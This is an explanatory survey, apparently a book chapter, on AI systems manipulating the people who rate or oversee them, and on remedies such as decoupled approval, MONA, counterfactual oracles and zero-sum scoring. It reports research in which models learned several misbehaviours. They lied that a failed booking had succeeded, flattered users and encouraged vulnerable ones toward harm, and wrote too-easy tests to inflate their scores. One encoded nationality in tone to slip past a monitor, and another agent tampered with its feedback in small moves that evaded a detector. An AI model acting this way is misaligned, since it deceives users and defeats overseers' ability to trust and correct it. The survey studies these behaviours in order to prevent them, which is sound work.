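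However, the conclusion depends on comparing the addicted person's satisfaction with the unaddicted person's. If the designer scored both outcomes by the preferences the person had beforehand, forcing the drug would be worth −1 and leaving the person alone would be worth 1. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar rule for AI systems, called current-reward-function optimisation, in which a system judges all future outcomes by its current reward function. Systems that follow some versions of this rule resist correction, because correcting them would stop them from pursuing their current goal. Judging everything by Hugh's current preferences also gives no weight to anything he later comes to care about for good reasons.

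The same numbers as in the heroin example could describe a harmless gift, such as a single sock. Someone who has no socks doesn't look for one, but someone who has been given one looks for another to match. Nobody would object to this gift. The formal argument therefore shows that a system can gain by changing what people want, but it doesn't identify which changes are wrong.

### When influence is legitimate

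When the planner tells Hugh that the hospital's tanks last a day, his rating drops from 0.9 to 0.2. A good planner should influence him this way, so banning all influence would leave him uninformed. Banning only false statements would still let a planner mislead him by choosing which true statements to make.

Unriggability suggests a partial test. Suppose Hugh thinks it equally likely that the tanks last a week or a day. He would rate the drainage 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so he now rates it 0.55. If the planner rings the hospital and reports whatever it hears, his rating will go up half the time and down half the time, and will still average 0.55. If the planner reports only good news, and Hugh doesn't notice its silence, the average is

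0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725

Every report is true, but the planner has raised the average rating by 0.175 only by choosing when to report. An auditor could check for this by comparing how readily the planner passes on good and bad news.

The test doesn't work for changes in what Hugh wants. Suppose the planner arranges for him to meet families who struggle with their water bills, and he decides that saving them money justifies some risk to the hospital. He could have learned something about morality, or the planner could have made him more likely to approve its cheap plans. His approval afterwards doesn't show which happened, since the person in the heroin example would also want more heroin afterwards. His consent beforehand is better evidence, but people sometimes come to value changes that they would have refused.

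*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem in a formal model where an AI system can influence how a person's reward function changes. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each either can allow undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. Other definitions are possible, but the result makes it unlikely that a standard formula can settle the question. Someone has to decide which changes to Hugh's preferences the planner may cause, and that is partly an ethical judgment.

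### What training on approval has produced

Experiments show that this kind of influence can emerge without anyone asking for it. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The chat model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the scenarios, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

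In one set of scenarios, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another set, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. A user who went ahead had a pleasant experience and often rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second setup is unrealistic.

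The model also became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged people who already wanted to take drugs or steal. Sycophancy doesn't necessarily corrupt feedback in the sense defined above. If a user already likes flattery, the thumbs-up accurately records a poor judgment, so protecting the record wouldn't help.

Williams and colleagues repeated the scenarios about personal problems with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Similarly, a planner serving fifty water managers could learn to hide problems in attachments sent to the one manager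 who never opened them, and a check on its average behaviour would probably miss this.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenarios, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

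The users were simulated, and the designers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. The results show what training can produce when feedback is exploitable, but not how often real feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to mislead human annotators about factual and coding answers, which makes the simulation more believable. Automated judges have the same problem, because systems trained against them can learn to exploit their weaknesses.

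Researchers later found models influencing other parts of the evaluation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a piece of code and then write the code. They rewarded the model for writing correct tests, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

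In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The trained model almost never set off the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion.

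The monitor may not be why the model hid the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used the code. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training. Either way, the hidden message is a problem for oversight, because someone like Hugh could read every summary and find nothing wrong.

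Such behaviour also appears in research not designed to provoke it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, mostly leaving out experiments designed to provoke manipulation. In one account, a system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. The collection can't show how common the behaviour is, because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, but it counters the objection that only contrived tests produce it.

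### Decoupled approval

In ordinary training, a system acts and then receives feedback on that same action. If the action tampers with the feedback, the system never receives an honest verdict on it. Uesato and colleagues propose separating the action a system takes from the action it gets feedback on. Their method, decoupled approval, works as follows for Hugh's planner:

1. The planner's current policy gives each available action a probability. The planner draws one action, a, to carry out.
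2. It draws a second action, k, independently from the same probabilities. The two may happen to be the same.
3. It carries out a and asks Hugh how much he approves of k.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the answer. The answer doesn't directly affect the probability of a.

Hugh's approval already takes account of what an action would lead to, so the training looks only at his answer and ignores later rewards.

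Suppose the planner has two actions, one honest and one that tampers with the feedback. Hugh's true approval is 0.6 for the honest action and 0.1 for tampering, but tampering sets all recorded feedback to 1. In ordinary training, the honest action gets a reward of 0.6 and tampering gets 1, so training makes tampering more common.

With decoupled approval, let p be the probability that the planner carries out the tampering action. Whichever action the query is about, the recorded answer is 1 with probability p, and otherwise it is Hugh's true approval. The average recorded approval is

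honest action: 0.6(1 − p) + p

tampering action: 0.1(1 − p) + p

The honest action therefore leads by 0.5(1 − p).

| Probability of tampering | Recorded approval, honest action | Recorded approval, tampering action | Lead of the honest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Training now favours honesty unless the planner always tampers, but honesty's advantage shrinks as tampering becomes more common. A planner that starts out tampering 90% of the time would need many more answers to learn to be honest than one that starts at 10%.

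Overwriting the feedback falls outside the guarantee that Uesato and colleagues prove. They assume additive, query-independent corruption, which means that a state s′ adds the same amount, c(s′), to the feedback on every action. If tampering added 0.9 to every answer, the honest action would lead by 0.5 however often the planner tampered. In general, the average change that training makes to the policy π is

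E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k)]

Here ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Because the planner drew a and k independently, the corruption adds its average value times E[∇log π(k)] to the average update. That expectation is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1, so on average training changes the policy just as it would with uncorrupted feedback.

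Uesato and colleagues accept that this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own feedback. Suppose the tampering action persuades Hugh that it deserves a 1 but doesn't change his other opinions. If the planner tampers with probability p, recorded approval averages 0.6 for the honest action and 0.1 + 0.9p for the tampering one. The honest action still scores higher when p is below about 0.56, but above that level training makes tampering more common. The misleading summary of the August drainage is close to this case, because it improves Hugh's view of one plan. Decoupled approval therefore seems to protect better against damaged records than against persuasion.

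The experiments tested damaged records by having an agent collect apples in a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks stored its feedback. The agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The table gives results for the task that Uesato and colleagues studied most closely, using the policy-gradient versions of the two approval methods.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
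|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent trained on approval of its own actions had no reason to seek out the blocks, though it did throw them when it passed on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

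In testing on an agent it hadn't been trained on, the tampering detector caught every episode with tampering. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it always reflected the value of each action. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate. Decoupling also makes Hugh's work harder, because he has to judge actions that nobody carried out.

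### Learning what Hugh would have wanted

Counterfactual preference learning defines a target that the system's own actions can't change. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the designer chooses a safe policy that interferes with people as little as possible. The system predicts the reward function it would have received if it had followed that policy, then maximises that reward function in the real world.

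For Hugh, the safe policy might be to send him only the engineers' original reports. The predictor would estimate how he would have rated the drainage after a year of those reports, and the planner would act on that estimate. Changing the real Hugh's mind would not raise these hypothetical ratings, because they come from a Hugh the planner never influenced. Under assumptions similar to those for the other methods, the planner would have an incentive to influence the real ratings only to make them better evidence about the hypothetical ones.

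Everitt and colleagues contrast this with direct learning, in which a system treats feedback as evidence about a fixed set of true preferences. A direct learner needs a correct account of how preferences produce behaviour, including behaviour the system has tampered with. The system in the heroin example was a direct learner with a wrong account. A counterfactual learner does not need that account if the way Hugh forms his ratings is stable and learnable, so that what the learner observes in the real world also holds in the hypothetical one.

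That condition is hard to meet because nobody observes the hypothetical year. The predictor has to infer what Hugh would have read, whom he would have met and what he would have concluded, and an error in any of these changes the values the planner acts on. The designer also has to choose the safe policy, and doing nothing isn't neutral if it leaves Hugh believing that the tanks last a week.

The planner may also ignore real corrections. Suppose it drains a small basin and the work uncovers a cracked pipe, so Hugh becomes more cautious about all drainage. The hypothetical Hugh never learned about the pipe, because the safe policy would not have drained that basin. A planner that serves the hypothetical Hugh's preferences might keep draining even after the real Hugh objects. The method also doesn't protect Hugh from everything the planner might do to find out what he thinks. Everitt and colleagues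 point out that a system could have a reason to interrogate people forcefully to learn more about their preferences.

### Approval over a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues instead limit how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for every later reward it helps bring about. A planner could spend spring persuading Hugh to accept one-line summaries, and training would reinforce the persuasion when those summaries earned high ratings in August.

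Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step, training reinforces an action only according to

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. If Hugh thinks inspecting a pump in March will prevent trouble in August, he can approve the inspection in March, and the planner learns to do it. The planner's reward in March does not include the high ratings that its own later summaries might receive. The planner can still act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to Hugh in advance.

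In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. In the coding experiment, MONA produced a lower measured score than ordinary training, but its code did better on the held-back tests. In the loan experiment, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

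MONA's protection depends on giving approval without observing the consequences. The researchers tested a version in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on the outcome. The hidden code came back because the summary's tone could influence the frozen copy. Christiano's imagined Hugh rates actions with hindsight, which MONA has to withhold.

Hugh therefore has to recognise a good action before its results arrive. The planner will not learn a clever pumping schedule that looks pointless to him, even if it would have saved the town a lot of money. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016 with the help of a move that baffled experts. They say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They intended the method for systems whose strategies people cannot check, and did not recommend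 it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes were less dangerous and easier to catch.

MONA also does not prevent manipulation within a single step, including sycophancy. If the planner writes a misleading summary and earns Hugh's approval in the same step, training still reinforces writing such summaries. Shorter steps help only if Hugh can judge each one accurately, and he cannot judge a summary accurately without another source of information about the basin. The town could have an engineer describe the plans instead, but this would take up some of the human time that the predictor was supposed to save.

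## Predictions that change their own answer

Suppose the town pays an engineer to describe every plan, so the planner can no longer influence Hugh. The prediction can still influence him if he sees it. If a note at the top of the form gives a 99% chance that he will approve, he may assume the plan is routine and approve it without reading further. The prediction would then be accurate, but it might not have been if he hadn't seen it.

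Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called such cases performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions forecasts of inflation, which change how consumers behave, and forecasts of crime, which change where police forces send their officers. A prediction can change Hugh's answer even if he never reads it. The town might pay the contractor a deposit because of a prediction that Hugh will approve, and he might then approve so as not to waste the money.

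### Two predictions that would both come true

Let p be the announced probability that Hugh will approve a plan, and let f(p) be the probability that he approves it once he has seen p. A prediction is self-confirming if

p = f(p)

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a p a fixed point. They count a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, because the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, but there may be several.

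Suppose the predictor announces the probability that Hugh will approve the August plan. If the announced probability is below 0.9, Hugh reads the plan carefully and approves it with probability 0.6. If it is 0.9 or higher, he skims the plan and approves it with probability 0.99. Announcements of 0.6 and 0.99 are therefore both correct, and any other is wrong. For example, if the predictor announces 0.8, the probability that Hugh approves is 0.6.

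A common way to score a forecaster is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. The expected scores of the two correct announcements are

0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.67

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06

If developers choose the predictor with the best score, they will get one that announces 0.99. The score measures only how predictable Hugh's answer is. Skimming a sound plan saves him an hour, and skimming an unsound one costs the hospital its reserve, but the score is −0.06 either way. A predictor that announced 0.01 would also score −0.06 if the announcement made him refuse 99% of plans unread.

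In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-confirming predictions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the best, although depositors would much prefer 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring self-confirming prediction is always the highest or the lowest one.

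Hubinger and colleagues worry that a powerful predictor could push the whole world towards predictability, which could endanger people because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They argue that people's refusal to carry out a plan that is predicted to end badly would not remove the danger, because it only favours futures that look good to the people reading the prediction. Even a future that looks bad to them can come about. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall gives each shareholder a reason to sell, which can lower the price even though all of them would rather it rose.

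### Why the best-scoring prediction is usually wrong

The logarithmic score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting its actual beliefs, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the report can affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate report, even when just one prediction is self-confirming. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the report affects the outcome, they find that the best report short of complete certainty is almost never self-confirming.

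Suppose Hugh is only mildly suggestible, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-confirming prediction is 0.6, which earns −0.67. If the predictor announces 0.8 instead, Hugh approves 70% of the time, and the expected score is

0.7 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.64

The predictor loses a little by overstating his approval but gains more by making him easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, using a different proper scoring rule. The average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, where the largest possible distance is about 1.41. In these simulations the probabilities changed linearly with the prediction, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the errors would be with real people.

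A different scoring rule can reduce the error when there are only two outcomes, such as approve and refuse. For any limit on how strongly the prediction can influence Hugh, the designer can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring report as close to accurate as they like. But every such rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. One extreme fixed point would also still score better than the others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so this would not work for ratings from 1 to 10.

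In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. His example of an audit is subpoenaing a financial institution's documents to see whether it misreported a figure. A neural network keeps no such documents, so an auditor would have to examine its internal workings to determine the probability it actually assigned, which nobody can yet do reliably.

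### When training creates the incentive

If Hugh gave all his ratings before he saw any predictions, the predictions cannot have influenced them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on these ratings rewards the predictor neither for using its influence on Hugh nor for ignoring it, so what it does once he starts reading its predictions depends on how it generalises. A language model's training text also includes people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and the model might learn to do the same.

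If training continues after Hugh starts reading the predictions, the result depends on the training method. In ordinary supervised learning, the developers adjust each prediction towards Hugh's answer, ignoring the prediction's effect on that answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this leads to a self-confirming prediction, without favouring one that makes Hugh's answer more predictable. Which self-confirming prediction it reaches depends on the starting point. In the example with two fixed points, a predictor that starts at 0.7 leads Hugh to read carefully and moves to 0.6, while one that starts at 0.92 leads him to glance quickly and moves to 0.99.

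The second predictor started with an overestimate, and after retraining, the town's records support it, even though nothing in this process rewards manipulation. This is probably the most likely form of the problem for a preference oracle, because it only requires developers to retrain the model on recent ratings. Careless approval also seems common, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

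Predictors have an incentive to favour 0.99 when developers reward or select them for scores that include the announcement's effect on Hugh. Reinforcement learning creates this incentive if it treats the announcement as an action and the score as its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings can also create it, if the search keeps the settings that produce the best total score. The town would create it too if it tried several predictors for a month each and kept the one with the best record. Hudson adds that a model may have learned to search internally for predictions with high expected scores, and that competition between companies can also select for predictors that influence outcomes. Supervised learning therefore removes one source of the incentive but leaves others.

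### An answer that confirms itself everywhere

Christiano defines considered judgment as J = R^J. This applies the condition p = f(p) to every question at once, since J must contain the answers Hugh gives when he can consult J. Christiano's Arbital essay describes a solution that nobody would want. Suppose an answer V, a kind of virus, leads Hugh to answer V to whatever question he is considering. If J returns V to every question, Hugh asks J for help with the drainage, reads V and writes down V. He does the same for every other question, so his answers match J's and the equation holds.

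V would also earn an excellent score, because an answer that never varies is easy to predict.

Christiano considers this extreme case unlikely. Hugh can answer some questions without help, and he is very unlikely to answer a simple sum with a complicated virus. It is also unclear whether any text could have that much power over a reader. Christiano takes more seriously the partial versions, in which a harmful answer spreads through related questions without copying itself perfectly.

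One of the search techniques Christiano suggests makes this more likely. After finding a good plan, Hugh could ask J the same question he is already working on, "What is the best plan?", and adopt J's answer if it seems better than his own. A plan that seems better to him than every alternative would then be a stable answer, even if he could never have found it himself. But the plan that seems best may only be the most persuasive, and Christiano calls the technique dangerous.

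His main reply, which he also gives about persuasive falsehoods, is that very detailed checking would catch any plausible failure. However, Hugh would do much of this checking with J. If he asks J whether an answer would mislead him, and J replies with V, he has already read V. The checking therefore helps only if Hugh starts with checks he can do alone.

If scrutiny isn't enough, Christiano would restrict Hugh to well-founded sets of questions, in which every chain ends in questions Hugh can answer without J. The drainage rating depends on how long the hospital's tanks last, which Hugh can find out with a phone call. Hugh's own answers at the ends of the chains determine all the others, so J can't return V everywhere unless Hugh would have written V unaided. Questions that depend on each other in a loop lack this protection. If White wins from position A exactly when White wins from position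 B, answering "yes" to both is as consistent as answering "no" to both, even though the game may be a draw.

The restriction rules out the search for the best plan described above, and it may also rule out some moral reflection. Hugh's view of the hospital rule may depend on what he thinks is fair to poorer households, while his idea of fairness depends partly on cases like the hospital's. People often revise such views together, but a well-founded set of questions would make him settle one first.

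### Scoring only unread predictions

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists performativity among the fundamental issues with the idea. A counterfactual oracle avoids the incentive to influence people because its designers score it only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the design, which would work as follows for Hugh:

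1. The predictor produces a prediction, and a random device decides whether to erase it, say one time in a hundred.
2. If the device erases it, Hugh rates the plan without seeing it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy and scores the predictor against his rating.
3. Otherwise the predictor receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and Hugh sees the prediction only afterwards.

The predictor can earn a reward only when Hugh hasn't seen its output, so it gains nothing by influencing him. Its best strategy is to predict what he would say unaided. If he reads plans carefully when he has no prediction, the answer in the earlier example is 0.6.

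Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when the network predicted 6. For that company, only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but not when people did.

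The second error is part of the design and is sometimes useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want warnings that prevent themselves from coming true. A prediction that Hugh will regret draining the basin is most valuable if it makes him cancel the work.

The main drawback is that this method produces little training data. If the device erases one prediction in a hundred, 100,000 plans yield only 1,000 ratings for training, and Hugh must give each of them without help. Nobody may influence the automatic scoring. When a prediction is erased, Hugh also can't ask a second predictor about the same plan, because the first would then have to predict what he says after reading the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system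 uses for planning. The town would not have to discard any real predictions, but the answers would depend on how well that model represents an unaided Hugh.

A counterfactual oracle also can't provide considered judgment in Christiano's sense. J can help Hugh only if he reads its answers, so erasing them would remove V but leave him with his unaided opinion.

Telling a language model in its prompt that nobody will read its answer is less reliable than actually erasing answers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that people would rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control. They prefer that people commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then describe that result in the prompt. But the model might still infer that an AI had tampered with the generator.

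Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem. If another town's model predicts what Hugh's predictor would have said, and people read that prediction, Hugh's predictor can still influence them. They conclude that the prompt would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI. They also consider asking only about the past, which a prediction can't affect, but Hugh needs ratings for plans the town hasn't carried out yet.

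Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of harmless answers. This seems a good defence against V, because a two-digit rating has little room for a message that could take over its reader, whereas Christiano's version of J can return files of up to a gigabyte. The design doesn't help Hugh with the choice between 0.6 and 0.99, because a short answer can still make itself true.

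### Comparing several predictors

The predictor could instead give a separate prediction for each way Hugh might respond, such as a 0.6 chance of approval if he reads the plan and 0.99 if he skims it. Both can be correct at once, because a prediction would have influenced his approval through whether he read or skimmed, and each of these already specifies which he does.

Predictions may influence which option people choose. Hudson illustrates this with an example by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a town will choose whichever of two repairs is predicted more likely to succeed. Repair A has a 50% chance of success and repair B has a 25% chance. If the predictor reports both honestly, the town chooses A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the predictor reports only a 20% chance for A and is honest about B, the town chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody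 discovers the false report because the town never carries out A. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action gets the best one.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and make their scores zero-sum. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Suppose both give A a 20% chance, so the town chooses B and each receives zero. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, the town chooses A, and the honest predictor's expected score is

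−0.69 − (−0.92) ≈ 0.22

A predictor no longer gains by steering the town towards a more predictable repair, because that would raise both predictors' scores equally. The town can judge each repair by the more favourable of the two predictions, by their average, or by the prediction of a predictor it picks at random. Hudson proves that under any of these rules, whenever neither predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the town takes the best action and both predictors have reported honestly on it. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

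It is harder to get honest predictions about the repairs that the town rejects. The town would sometimes have to choose at random among the repairs it finds acceptable, so it would occasionally carry out a worse one. It also has to describe its options precisely. If it asks about "draining the north basin" without naming a month, the prediction can still influence which month it chooses. Precise descriptions make the list of options very long, but Hudson shows that the town can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the list in half and choosing between the halves, which takes about 24 comparisons for ten million plans.

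Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training procedure rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, the models became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the simulated decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, both kept improving. In models that had already learned to manipulate the decision, competition between two different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

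The proofs assume that all the predictors have access to the same true probabilities. The method still worked in a part of the experiment where the competing predictions differed, but Hudson has not tested it on real data or human decision-makers. In Hugh's town, only one predictor might have information about the hospital's tanks. If the other rated the drainage more highly, a town that followed the more favourable prediction would be relying on the less informed predictor.

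## Questions unlike those the predictor was trained on

A scoring rule rewards accuracy on the questions a predictor receives, so a predictor can score well and still be useless on the ones that matter. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* gives an extreme example. In Christiano's first design, the predictor learns from Hugh's answers to random questions, each a computer file of random data. Nearly all such files are meaningless, so a predictor could get 99.999% of the questions right by learning what Hugh writes when he opens one, and still be wrong about every question that makes sense.

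### Learning which questions people ask

Christiano's remedy is to have the predictor generate its own training questions, and to train it to generate the kind that people really ask. This changes the occasional sessions in which Hugh answers a question himself:

1. The predictor generates a question of the kind it expects to receive, and Hugh answers it with the predictor's help.
2. A coin toss decides what the training log gains. On heads, it gains the generated question and Hugh's answer. On tails, it gains one of the real questions that the predictor has just received, either from the original user or from Hugh, without an answer.

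A marker before each entry shows whether it is a heads or a tails entry. The predictor uses the tails entries to learn which questions arise and the heads entries to learn how Hugh answers them. If the generated questions have the same distribution as the real ones, the predictor can no longer do well in training by getting good at nonsense questions.

The remedy depends on the predictor being good at generating questions, and Christiano assumed a very powerful one. A weaker predictor that never generates a question about droughts would never receive Hugh's answer to one. The generated questions also imitate past ones, so they lag behind when people start asking about something new.

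Even a perfect match between the two sets of questions limits only the average error. If Ĥ wildly overrates one plan in every 100,000, then 1,000 questions for Hugh have only about a 1% chance of including such a plan, but a planner that searches ten million plans will find about 100 of them.

### When the world changes and when the planner searches

A predictor can face unfamiliar questions because the world has changed. Suppose it was trained on ratings Hugh made during wet winters, and now it is August. The change of season is unrelated to the predictor's mistakes, so the predictor may overrate some summer plans and underrate others. Hugh could discover the problem by rating a random sample of summer plans himself.

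A language model's general knowledge helps with this kind of shift. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalled once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a beautiful house of cards. A language model can now predict that the owner would probably object. Similarly, a predictor built on a language model would have the information that water is scarcer in August even if Hugh's forms never mentioned it. Dragan still worries that developers can't reliably turn this knowledge into the goal a system optimises. In one of her examples, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a scheme to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it accepted the scheme when it had to answer only yes or no.

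The planner can also cause the shift. It proposes plans that no engineer would have written and tends to select the ones that Ĥ overrates, so rating a random sample of plans might not reveal the problem.

Dragan describes two ways this can happen. The training data may lack a harmful feature that lies on the best route to the goal, such as lava that a robot never encountered in training. Or a feature may be good in small amounts but bad in large ones. For instance, raters may like a few emojis, so the model learns to put emojis in everything. Similarly, if Hugh had approved every plan that rested a pump overnight to save electricity, the planner might propose resting all the pumps for a fortnight.

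### Why the winning plan disappoints

Even harmless-looking random errors make the winning plan worse than it appears. Write a plan's predicted score as

U = V + X

where V is its true quality and X is the predictor's error, both measured from the average plan. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

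A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the true quality to expect from a plan with score u:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected true quality is half the score, or about 2.3. The other half is luck.

| Plans considered | Top predicted score | Expected true quality of that plan |
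|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The disappointment grows as the planner considers more plans, but so does the true quality of the plan it chooses. With a perfect predictor, the best of 1,000 plans would have a quality of 3.2. The errors therefore leave the town with a worse plan, but they don't make the search harmful.

Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the options perfectly. It also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that with more search, the true result can steadily improve, improve and then worsen, worsen from the start, or worsen and then improve. Which of these happens depends on how the errors relate to the options that the search favours.

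### Errors that cancel the gain

Now suppose that one plan in 100 has an error above 10, one in 10,000 has an error above 100, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. True quality still has a standard deviation of 1, so even the best of a million plans is only about 4.9 better than average. If the planner considers 10,000 plans, the largest error will probably be around 100, and it will usually exceed the second largest by far more than any difference in quality. The planner will therefore choose the plan with the largest error, almost regardless of its quality. That plan's expected quality is close to zero, the same as a random plan's.

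Errors like these are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, the expected quality of the options that reach a required score falls back to the average as that score rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also proved that if the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, stronger optimisation can raise quality indefinitely.

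Kwa and colleagues investigated which case applies in practice by examining the scores that two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for texts constructed to score highly found only small gains. This is encouraging, but they measured scores, not errors, and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

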